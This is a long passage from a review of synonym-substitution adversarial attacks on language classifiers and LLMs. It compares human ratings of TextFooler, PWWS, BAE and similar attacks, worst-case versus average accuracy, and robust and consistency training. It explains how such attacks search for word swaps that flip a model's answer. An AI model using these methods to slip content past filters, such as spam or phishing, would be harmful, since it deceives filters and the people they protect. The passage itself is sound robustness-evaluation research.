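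Some of the printed examples do look like luck. In one, "less than" becomes "less Ethan". Qwen2.5-Math-7B first restates the question with "less than", so it recovered the intended wording, and then makes a mistake in the last step of a long calculation. Another example only changes "The" to "the". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lists the proper divisors of 220 correctly but gives their sum as 220 instead of 284. Either error could just as well have happened on the original question. Of the nine examples in the appendix, three change only a capital letter, and only one, "Below" to "under", clearly uses a synonym.

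In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment to test whether repeated sampling could explain the failures found by a related attack. In the attack, one language model rewrites a whole problem up to 15 times, while another checks that the meaning is unchanged and the target model's answer is wrong. The target runs at temperature 0, which largely removes random variation between runs. Hou and colleagues attribute the failures to the rewriting, not to repeated sampling. Their attack changes whole sentences, however, so it is still unknown what share of failures is due to chance in a test that changes one word.

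Hou and colleagues also found that the attack's success rate depends strongly on the number of tries. The attack made Llama-3-8B fail on 64% of the GSM8K problems it had originally solved, and on 88% when they allowed up to 50 rewrites per problem.

Other papers account for the model's own variability when they measure robustness. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) gives a model one score for consistency when the same prompt is repeated and another for consistency when the prompt is reworded. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares the spread of responses to the original and altered prompts, and tests whether the difference is larger than the model's ordinary variation would produce. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends 4, 8 or 16 samples per item instead of one.

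With little extra compute, a tester can check whether a substitution found by the search caused the model's failure by running the original and altered questions, say, 20 more times each. The wording matters if the model fails in most of the new runs with "less Ethan" and hardly any with "less than", but not if it fails about once with each.

The older classifiers don't have this problem, because they always give the same answer to the same text. If TextFooler finds an altered review that BERT misclassifies, the same copy of BERT will misclassify it again on every later run.

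### Altered questions with different answers

Luck cannot explain the losses of o3 and GPT-4o, because neither model was used in the search. If Gemma-3-27B had only made a random addition error, there would be no reason to expect o3 to make an error on the same question.

The size of these losses is suspicious for another reason. The search lowered Gemma-3-27B's GSM8K accuracy by 20.31 points, or about a fifth of the questions. If o3 received only those questions in altered form, nearly all of its 15.88 points of additional errors must come from them, which means it failed on almost four out of five. For GPT-4o, the share would be even higher. It is hard to believe that a model that solves 97% of these problems would fail on most of the altered ones after a harmless change to one word.

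A simpler explanation is that many of the altered questions have a different correct answer. In an example that *MSCR* prints for Gemma-3-27B, someone buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, and the value rises "by 150%". That makes the house worth $200,000 and the profit $70,000. The altered question has the value rise "to 150%", which makes the house worth $120,000 and produces a loss of $10,000. A model that reported this loss would be wrong according to the original answer. (Gemma-3-27B answered $65,000.)

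The sources of candidates make such cases likely. *MSCR* says that the initial candidates may include antonyms, and none of the filters it describes removes them. The target model's word vectors have not been counter-fitted, so "less" may well be a neighbour of "more". BERT proposes words that fit the gap, and "to 150%" fits as well as "by 150%". One such swap may do little harm in a film review, but a mathematics problem often depends on a single preposition. The second language model could catch some of these cases by solving the altered question, but *MSCR* does not report how many that model rejected.

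The losses could also come from a real sensitivity to wording that all three models share. To tell the two explanations apart, people would have to solve a sample of the altered questions and count how many answers had changed. On MATH500, the two OpenAI models lost less than half as much as Gemma-3-27B, so luck or weaknesses specific to Gemma may account for more of its drop there.

### Worst case and average case

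Even a perfect attack, with valid synonyms and no random errors, measures something different from a test with fixed substitutions. Suppose there are n texts, and that Vᵢ is the set of allowed versions of text i. Let c(v) be 1 if the model answers version v correctly and 0 if not. Then:

average-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ (mean of c(v) over all v in Vᵢ)

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ (minimum of c(v) over all v in Vᵢ)

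Suppose a model classifies 100 versions of each text and gets one version of every text wrong. Its average-case accuracy is 99% and its worst-case accuracy is 0%.

An attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find more failures. A lower bound requires a proof, which a later section covers. Worst-case accuracy can also fall as the set of allowed versions grows, so accuracy under attack means little without a description of the candidates and the limits on the search.

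Jin and colleagues measured how much TextFooler gains by aiming at influential words. They had it replace the same share of words in each text, but chosen at random:

| BERT's accuracy | Film reviews (MR) | News topics | SNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original texts | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| Random words replaced | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |
| Influential words replaced | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |

Most of the damage on the first two datasets depends on which words the program replaces. The middle row still overstates the average damage, because the program picked the most harmful synonym for each random word. The random baseline in the PWWS study has a similar bias. It picks synonyms at random but keeps replacing words until the model's answer changes. It lowered one network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.6% to 45.4%, while PWWS lowered it to 5.5%. To measure the average case, a tester has to choose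 the substitutions without looking at the model's answers, as Zgreabăn and colleagues did when they found a flip rate of about 3%.

Synonym substitutions that cause one model to fail often don't cause another to fail. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the altered IMDB reviews that an LSTM network had misclassified. On SNLI, it correctly classified only 59.3% of the altered pairs that ESIM had misclassified, possibly because one bad synonym is more likely to change the correct label when the sentence is short.

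Some studies report figures between the two extremes. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies each kind of alteration to a whole benchmark and reports the range of results from best to worst, along with the drop for the kind that is most harmful overall, rather than for each question. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) finds that Llama-2-13b-chat's responses to the same request can score twice as high for quality with the best phrasing as with the worst.

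Whether a tester needs worst-case or average accuracy depends on who will choose the words. A spammer can reword a message until it gets past a filter, so the filter's worst-case accuracy matters, and a successful attempt counts even if it took a thousand queries. A pupil typing in a mathematics problem picks one wording without knowing which ones the model handles badly, so average accuracy is the better guide. Accuracy under attack would make the model look much less reliable here than it will be in use.

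## What human readers say about the substituted text

A synonym attack exposes a fault in a model only if the altered text keeps its original label. Most researchers who published an attack asked people to check this, but very few people. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) counted 20 readers for the genetic attack, 6 for PWWS and 2 for TextFooler. Later researchers recruited more readers and worded their questions differently, and the altered texts did much worse.

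Jin and colleagues took 100 film reviews and 100 SNLI pairs that TextFooler had altered, mixed them with the originals and had two native English speakers label them all. The original and altered versions received the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. The judges also rated each altered text as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91 for reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. The altered texts scored about 0.2 points below the originals for grammar on a five-point scale.

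These figures may even understate how often substitution preserved the label, because people don't always give the same text the same label twice. But Jin and colleagues print some bad substitutions, such as changing "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to the word "similar" because people tend to call two sentences similar when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

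Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers both versions with the differences highlighted, and asked how far they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each of 100 successful alterations for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had proposed. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

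They then made TextFooler's filters stricter until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. This took a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the old and new word, where the original program had allowed 0.5 by their account and 0.7 by that of Jin and colleagues. It also took a minimum of 0.98 between the sentences, and they added a grammar checker. The attack on BERT then mostly failed:

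| Dataset | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, strict filters | Attack success, original filters | Attack success, strict filters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

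The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in success. Removing it raised success on the MR reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised success only to 11.6%.

Some of the attacks that disappeared may have been valid, because a similarity threshold discards good substitutions along with bad ones. BERT may therefore be more vulnerable to true synonyms than it appears in the last column. Some of the remaining failures are real. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched BERT's answer from negative to positive.

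Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, had people rate single substitutions made by TextFooler, PWWS and two attacks that take their candidates from a masked language model, BERT-Attack and BAE. For each attack, ten people rated each of 100 word pairs without context, and five people rated each of 100 substitutions shown in a short fragment of the text. They rated whether the change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

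| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet. People rated its word pairs about as highly as TextFooler's without context but lower in context, as would happen if some synonyms fit a different sense of the original word. BAE had the lowest ratings even though it required the highest sentence similarity of the four attacks, so a high automatic similarity score doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

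Hauser and colleagues are best known for a more dramatic figure, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. Nobody rated whole texts to obtain it. They counted an altered text as valid only if every substitution in it was valid, and estimated the share with this formula:

P(valid text) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · vⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of altered texts with i substitutions, and v is the share of single substitutions that people accept. For TextFooler, v is 24%, so a text has a 24% chance of being valid with one substitution, 6% with two and 1% with three. The average over all texts is about 4%.

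The formula assumes that good substitutions are distributed at random. Hauser and colleagues consider the result generous, since readers probably become less tolerant as changes accumulate. But good substitutions may cluster in texts that are easy to reword. If every text had the same number of changes and the good ones all fell in the same texts, 24% of the texts would be valid instead of 4%. The ratings of single substitutions are therefore much firmer evidence than the 96–99% estimate.

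TextFooler's similarity check also has a flaw that the ratings alone would not show. It compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not with the original, so a series of small changes can each pass even when the final text is far from the original. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original at the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

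### Asking for the label itself

A test of a sentiment classifier doesn't need the exact meaning to survive, only the sentiment. Three studies asked readers about that directly.

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest survey, with 378 participants, nine attacks and more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. Participants first saw one text at a time, chose "positive" or "negative", and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. Later they saw altered texts beside their originals and rated from 1 (no) to 4 (yes) whether the meaning was the same. The table gives six of the nine attacks. CLARE is another attack that uses a masked language model.

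| Texts | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

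Readers disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of the unaltered texts (first row), so disagreement at that rate on the altered texts should not be attributed to the substitutions. Suppose a fraction q of the altered texts really switched sentiment, and readers misjudged 11.2% of all texts. Then 0.888(1 − q) + 0.112q = 0.719, so q is about 22%. If that fraction had instead become so unclear that readers guessed, q would be about 44%. For TextFooler, the first calculation gives only 4%, and the difference from the originals was not statistically significant.

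*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reported lower rates. Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts, which came from twelve attacks on three models. Some of these attacks misspell words instead of replacing them. The workers confirmed the label for about 81% of the abusive comments but only 48% to 52% of the sentiment texts. An insulting comment usually stays insulting when one insult changes, whereas a short review may depend on a single adjective, which explains much of the gap. In one example, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic".

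The scoring was also strict. A film review with a middle rating of 3 counted as having lost its original label, so an altered review failed even if it had only become lukewarm. The workers did not rate the original texts, so it is unclear how many of those would also have failed.

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people choose substitute words better than algorithms do. In the study, 43 crowd workers attacked RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by replacing single words in IMDB reviews without adding or deleting any. After each change they saw the model's new confidence, and colours showed them which words influenced it most. They fooled the model on 86% of reviews when they were free to ignore meaning and grammar, and on 48.8% of 170 reviews when they had to preserve both.

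A separate group then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results, averaging 3.55 raters per text. Only 58% of the workers' successful alterations kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler and 82% to 86% for three other programs. The workers were told to preserve the meaning, but the display also rewarded them each time the model's confidence fell, and they could easily lower its confidence that a review was negative by making the review less negative.

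Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between the workers' texts and the programs' among the alterations that preserved the sentiment. This is only weak evidence that the two are equally natural, since fewer than 50 of the workers' texts remained in the comparison. The workers needed far fewer queries, about 11 per successful text, compared with 515 for TextFooler and more than 3,500 for the genetic attack.

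### Counting synonyms in the right sense

Ratings show that substitutions go wrong but don't explain why. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) looks for the cause in the word lists that attacks use.

Their main example is the review sentence "I highly recommend it". In WordNet, one sense of "recommend" means to express a good opinion and has the synonym "commend". Another means to push for something and has the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools the synonyms of all senses, so it may produce "I highly urge it".

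To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 texts from AG News, a collection of news items on four topics, that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. A program assigned a WordNet sense to each original word and checked whether the replacement belonged to that sense. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% belonged to the same sense and 75.4% to a different one. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a verb in another tense.

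They then took the words that TextFooler had replaced and looked at 30 candidates for each from three sources: the nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, BERT's guesses with the word hidden, and BERT's guesses with the word visible. The average list contained:

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
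| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

An attack could still produce good text from such lists if its filters removed the bad candidates, but Chiang and Lee found that the usual filters do this poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, word similarity scored 0.98 at separating right-sense synonyms from antonyms but only 0.63 at separating them from wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.43 at separating them from other forms of the original word, so raising the threshold favours substitutions like "recommends" for "recommend".

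Sentence similarity scores were no better at detecting bad substitutions. Replacing up to ten words with random common ones left the score at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often use a threshold of about 0.85 or lower. The grammar checker that Morris and colleagues had added missed most wrong verb forms. When Chiang and Lee introduced an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms per sentence into 1,039 correct sentences, the checker found 0.97 errors per sentence.

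Their headline figure of 20.2% doesn't establish whether PWWS chose replacements badly or the software misidentified the senses. The senses came from NLTK, a software library whose built-in method is the error-prone Lesk algorithm. If every word had five senses with equally many synonyms, a tool that picked senses at random would count 20% of the replacements as matches, no matter how well PWWS had chosen.

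The ratings from Hauser and colleagues are useful here because they don't depend on any tool for identifying word senses. People accepted only 13% of PWWS's substitutions in context, so most of the substitutions were bad, even if 75.4% is not the exact share of sense mismatches.

The 0.22 needs more caution, because a word can be a good replacement without being listed as a synonym. TextFooler changed "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore", and WordNet does not list "shore" as a synonym of "beach". Chiang and Lee acknowledge that nobody rated the large group in the last row of the table. People accepted 24% of TextFooler's final substitutions, although right-sense synonyms were less than 1% of its typical candidates. Its filters may explain some of that difference, but the last row probably included many acceptable words.

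A sense mismatch also doesn't always change the label. "I highly urge it" is a strange sentence, but readers will still take it as praise at the end of a film review.

### Label, meaning and naturalness

That sentence explains how all these studies can be right. An altered text can keep its label without keeping its meaning, and it can keep its meaning without reading like something a person would write. Requiring the label, then also the meaning, then also natural wording gives three increasingly strict standards of validity. TextFooler passes the first quite well and does badly on the other two:

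| Standard | Study | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | Jin and colleagues | same label for 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs |
| Same label | Mozes and colleagues | same sentiment for 93% of IMDB reviews |
| Same label | Dyrmishi and colleagues | original label for 85.9%, against 88.8% of unaltered texts |
| Same meaning | Morris and colleagues | average of 3.28 out of 5 |
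| Same meaning | Hauser and colleagues | 24% of single substitutions accepted |
| Same meaning | Dyrmishi and colleagues | average of 2.47 out of 4 |
| Natural wording | Morris and colleagues | readers suspected 57% of altered texts and 19% of originals |
| Natural wording | Dyrmishi and colleagues | readers suspected 61.5% of altered texts and 21.4% of originals |

Studies that applied the same standard mostly agree, despite differences in their datasets and raters.

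A text can read naturally and still fail the other two standards. Readers found BAE's texts less suspicious than TextFooler's, but their labels for BAE's texts were little better than chance. Mozes and colleagues print a review in which TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" in the phrase "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", reversing its meaning. Readers found the altered review fairly natural, rating it 4 out of 5. Because the rest of it was scathing, they still gave it the most negative rating possible, but RoBERTa classified it as positive.

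The attack did find a fault in RoBERTa, which misclassified that review because it gave too much weight to one cheerful word in an angry text. This was not a failure to recognize synonyms, since "neatest" is not a synonym of "dullest". Testing whether a model understands synonyms requires the second standard, but the first may be enough for testing whether a sentiment classifier can handle odd wording.

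In natural language inference (NLI), preserving the label and preserving the meaning are nearly the same requirement. A small change of meaning, such as "kid" to "girl", can turn an entailment into a neutral pair, which may be why Jin and colleagues found less agreement on SNLI than on film reviews. Natural wording matters most when someone wants to deceive people as well as a model. A phishing message that gets past the filter but reads like a bad translation may not fool its recipient.

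Unnatural wording can also mislead a tester about the cause of an error, because some errors that seem to be about meaning may instead come from rare words. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original and replacement words appeared in BERT's fine-tuning data. On AG News, the words TextFooler removed had appeared a median of 736 times, and their replacements a median of 18 times.

### Words that fit the context

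Choosing substitutes with a language model takes the whole sentence into account but does not reliably preserve meaning, because an antonym can fit the gap as well as a synonym does. BAE and BERT-Attack chose words this way in 2020, and their low ratings reflect this problem.

Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, try to balance how well a substitute fits the sentence with how well it keeps the original meaning. Their method, ConCat, gives RoBERTa the original sentence followed by a copy with the target word hidden, so the model has the old word as context when it fills the gap. A filter then uses WordNet to remove antonyms and, by the paper's description, also synonyms and hypernyms, because the aim is a word that suits the sentence, not necessarily one that means the same.

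In a survey, 21 of the researchers' colleagues chose among substitutes suggested by ConCat, by an earlier method and by the human annotators of CoInCo, a standard lexical substitution dataset. Across 60 questions, they chose ConCat's suggestions 44% of the time and the annotators' 33%. For "hissed" in "It hissed thoughtfully", most respondents preferred "whisper, say, mutter" to the annotators' "buzz, hoot, say".

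The respondents chose the most suitable word but were not asked whether it kept the original meaning. Some of the other printed examples clearly change the meaning. ConCat suggests "complained" for "fumed", "screens" for computer "chips", and "written" for "sent" in a sentence about sending someone a list. These suggestions may be useful to a writer, but a robustness test that treated them as synonyms would contain many wrong labels.

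Human suggestions are also an imperfect standard. CoInCo's annotators suggested "consummate" as a substitute for "whole" in "Tasha is not the whole of what happened", but it is a synonym for a different sense of the word.

Vladika and colleagues replaced words throughout 10,000 AG News items and trained a small classifier on the results. Its accuracy was 88.4% on the original items, 87.4% with a quarter of the words replaced, and 83.0% with all of them replaced. A topic label can therefore remain correct after changes that would invalidate an NLI pair, so a high rate of preserved topics is weak evidence that the replacements were synonyms.

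Language models did much better in the study by Zgreabăn and colleagues, described earlier, where at least 91% of the altered items passed a manual check. But the task was easier because the same new word went into both sentences of an NLI pair, so it did not have to be a synonym of the original.

### How wrong labels limit what a drop can mean

Few testers can have people read every altered item, so some wrong labels will remain. Each one can make a correct answer count as an error. If 5% of the altered items have wrong labels, those labels alone could lower the model's measured accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

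Wrong labels can also hide failures. A model that overlooks a change in the correct answer and repeats its old one gets credit for it. A wrong label can affect the mark only for its own item, so if D is the measured drop and e the share of altered items with wrong labels, both in percentage points:

D − e ≤ true drop ≤ D + e

With a measured drop of 8 points and 5% wrong labels, the true drop is somewhere between 3 and 13 points.

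For an attack, e has to be the error rate among the altered texts that the search selects, which can be much higher than the rate among all candidates. If each candidate independently has a 5% chance of changing the correct answer, a search through 20 candidates per text could "succeed" on about 64% of the texts (1 − 0.95²⁰) even against a model that never makes a mistake.

TextFooler's results still hold after this correction if only the label matters. It lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI by 85.4 points, and the two judges gave 15% of the altered pairs a different label. Even if BERT was right about all of those pairs, the drop would shrink by only about 13 points, leaving more than 70. The 15% figure comes from just 100 pairs, but no plausible error in it could account for the whole drop. The same can't be said of BAE's results on short reviews, because readers could hardly tell which label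 the altered texts should have.

Smaller drops require checking more items. If a person reads 100 randomly chosen altered items and finds five wrong labels, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, so wrong labels might account for all of a measured drop of 8 points. If the person reads 1,000 items and finds 50 wrong labels, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 7%, which is enough to show that at least part of the drop comes from the model.

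## Training on substituted examples and proofs that cover every synonym

Developers can also use the rules to train a model, by adding altered sentences to the training data so that the model learns which swaps matter. Some train a model so that a program can prove that no swap from a given list will change its answer. Wrong labels do more harm in training than in a test, because the model learns them.

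### Rules help most where data are scarce

In 2018, Kang and colleagues used AdvEntuRe's rules to train Decomposable Attention, one of the models that did badly on Breaking NLI. The dictionary and paraphrase rules could apply in more than 17 million ways, enough to swamp the real data. So for each small batch of real pairs, their program picked three applicable rules per source and sentence, made new pairs, and kept a random selection with the same mix of labels as the batch. It kept at most one new pair per real pair on SNLI and one for every two real pairs on SciTail. The program made a fresh selection for every batch because a fixed one would have contained only a few word relations, which the model could have memorised.

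They also tried putting the same kind of knowledge into the word vectors. This method, retrofitting, moves the vectors of related words closer together before training starts. On SNLI, the test accuracies were:

| Share of the training data | Ordinary training | With rule-made examples | With retrofitted vectors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 57.68% | 60.45% | 57.04% |
| 10% | 75.03% | 77.11% | 73.45% |
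| 50% | 82.77% | 83.51% | 81.18% |
| 100% | 84.52% | 84.40% | 84.14% |

The gain from the rules shrinks from 2.8 points to zero as real data are added. A likely reason is that the model can learn most of the word relations SNLI's test set requires from half a million real pairs, so the rules add little except wrong labels.

On the full SciTail dataset, the rules raised accuracy by 4.7 points, from 74.3% to about 79%. This fits the pattern of larger gains with less training data, because SciTail has only about 24,000 training pairs, less than half as many as a 10% sample of SNLI. The pattern is less consistent within SciTail, where the full set of rules raised accuracy by only 3.3 points with a tenth of the training data.

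Retrofitted vectors lowered accuracy on SNLI at every sample size. On SciTail, they raised accuracy by 3 and 7 points on the two smallest samples and lowered it on the larger ones. A vector can record that two words are related, but the model still has to learn what the relation implies for a pair of sentences, which a rule-generated example shows directly.

Kang and colleagues also tried each source of rules separately on small samples:

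| Source of the rules | SNLI, 5% of the data | SciTail, 10% of the data |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 69.18% | 60.84% |
| PPDB | 72.81% | 65.52% |
| SICK | 71.32% | 67.49% |
| WordNet | 71.54% | 64.67% |
| Hand-written negation rule | 71.15% | 69.05% |
| All four | 71.31% | 64.16% |

PPDB helped most on SNLI, where crowd workers often wrote hypotheses by lightly rewording the premise. The negation rule helped most on SciTail. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model with only 2,300 training pairs learns to rely on shared words. They suggest that negated sentences correct this because a negated copy shares nearly all its words with the original but does not follow from it.

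Combining all four sources gave worse results on SciTail than using any one alone. This may be because the number of new pairs is capped, so each source supplies fewer of them when combined. Chance may also play a part, because the paper reports only one result per setting and no measure of variation between training runs.

The negation rule also raised accuracy on the 201 SNLI test pairs that contain a word like "not" or "never" from 76.64% to 82.74%, a gain of about 12 pairs. More than half of the 201 are contradictions, and the rule labels every negated copy a contradiction, so the model may partly have learned to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "not".

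Only the word vectors in Decomposable Attention were pretrained. BERT's pretraining raised scores on Breaking NLI much more than AdvEntuRe's rules raised them on SNLI, so a current model has less to learn about common words from a dictionary than Decomposable Attention did.

### Learning to ignore antonyms too

Training on synonym substitutions rewards a model for keeping its answer when a word changes. Too much of this training teaches the model to ignore changes that should alter its answer. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether this happens in practice.

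In one study, researchers trained BERT on MultiNLI with the method from *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), which replaces words with random synonyms at every training step. They then attacked the model in two ways. In the synonym attack, they looked for swaps that changed a correct answer. In the antonym attack, they replaced a single word with its WordNet antonym and counted a success if the model kept its old answer. In one pair, a hypothesis about employers who "have continued to operate motor vehicles" became one about an employee, and an ordinarily trained BERT still answered "entailment" with 99.5% confidence.

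SAFER's training cut the synonym attack's success rate from about 37% to 11%, but the antonym attack's success rate rose from 57% to 63%. With RoBERTa, it rose from 56% to 67%.

To counter this, Chen and colleagues added a penalty based on distances inside the model. For each training text x, a program makes a version s with synonyms and a version a with an antonym. With d for the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, the penalty is:

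max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a))

The margin m states how much further away the antonym version should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the synonym version is at a distance of 0.2, the antonym version at 0.3, and m is 1. The penalty is then 0.9, and training can reduce it by pulling the synonym version closer or pushing the antonym version away. These are the results for BERT on MultiNLI:

| Training | Accuracy | Antonym attack succeeds | Synonym attack succeeds |
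|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 56.5% | 21.7% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 63.3% | 10.6% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 34.3% | 25.7% |

Balanced training improved on ordinary training in both respects without reducing accuracy. But models trained this way still failed on synonyms more than twice as often as those trained with SAFER. On Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, the antonym attack's success rate against BERT rose from 45% to 50% with SAFER and fell to 16% with balanced training.

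A2T trains on synonym swaps that an attack has found. It reduced synonym failures considerably and left antonym failures about the same, so it seems possible to gain some protection against synonym swaps without making antonym failures worse. The two goals conflict when training enforces synonym robustness more strongly. The conflict also grew when Chen and colleagues trained with smaller batches.

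The antonym figures can count correct answers as errors, because an antonym doesn't always change the label. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which supports a hypothesis about outdoor activities even if "great" becomes "bad". A model that keeps its answer in this case is right, but the attack is counted as a success. They report no human check of the labels. The comparison between training methods is more reliable than any single rate, because all the models faced the same kind of attack.

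### Consistency training for large language models

Recent work on large language models trains them to answer reworded prompts alike. One method, Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning (PPCL), shows the model a request and an altered version of it, which may contain synonyms, similar-sounding words or a full paraphrase, as *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes. The training loss has three parts:

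loss = λ₁ · (error on the original) + λ₂ · (error on the altered version) + λ₃ · (difference between the two outputs)

The weights λ set the importance of each part. Without the error terms, a model could reduce the last term to zero by giving the same output for every input. For this reason, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds an accuracy term when training a model to answer yes-or-no questions about medical images.

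In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared PPCL with simpler training on four Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 48 datasets, each with several wordings of its instructions, and tested on 11 datasets from other tasks. They scored answers by Rouge-L, which measures, from 0 to 1, how closely an answer matches the reference text.

Most of the benefit came simply from training on varied wordings. On the smallest Llama model, using one wording per batch but varying it between batches raised the score with the worst wording to 0.363, from 0.210 when training used one wording throughout. By this measure, PPCL did not beat the best of these simple schedules on any of the four models, although it did best on the larger Llama by a separate accuracy measure. CoIN, which aligns the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts,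 was ahead only on the larger Qwen model.

The reason seems to be that consistency did not carry over to new tasks. On the two Llama models, PPCL made the outputs for different wordings more alike than any other method did on material like the training data, but this advantage disappeared on the unseen tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune the weight of the consistency term for every model, so better settings might narrow the difference.

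After every method tested, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40–57% of performance. The wordings differ in structure as well as vocabulary, so this figure does not isolate the effect of synonyms. It also does not measure how models handle antonyms. All the wordings describe the same task, so a model that had become less sensitive to real changes in meaning would lose no points.

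In the thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, which extends this comparison, Sadrieh (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the training step. Each wording pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and for 57% of the parameters at least two wordings push in opposite directions. Averaging the pushes cancels about a fifth of their strength. Sadrieh instead keeps only the pushes that agree with the majority direction for each parameter. In models where training could change every parameter, this nearly halved the variation in scores on individual items, with little loss of accuracy.

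The thesis also explains that overall scores can understate the problem, because a wording that hurts one question may help another and the two effects cancel. On average, 54% of the variation on individual items came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular item. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that training on paraphrased questions made small models as consistent as much larger ones, but it measures consistency by the spread of accuracy across paraphrases, where such effects also cancel.

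A model that handles rewording well after fine-tuning may already have done so before. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) therefore uses a fixed set of paraphrased instructions to test the same model before and after fine-tuning.

In AI safety research, "consistency training" can also mean training a model to respond to a prompt that contains flattery, pressure or a trick meant to get around its rules as it would if the prompt didn't contain them. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends such methods to several new kinds of manipulation, but not to synonym swaps.

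### Too many versions to test

Testing alone can rarely show that no synonym substitution will make a model fail, however the model was trained. If each word in a ten-word sentence can be kept or replaced with one of three synonyms, the sentence has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 versions. A program that tested 100 versions a second would need almost three hours to test them all. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues calculated in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) that IMDB film reviews have a median of 10³¹ versions, too many for any computer to test.

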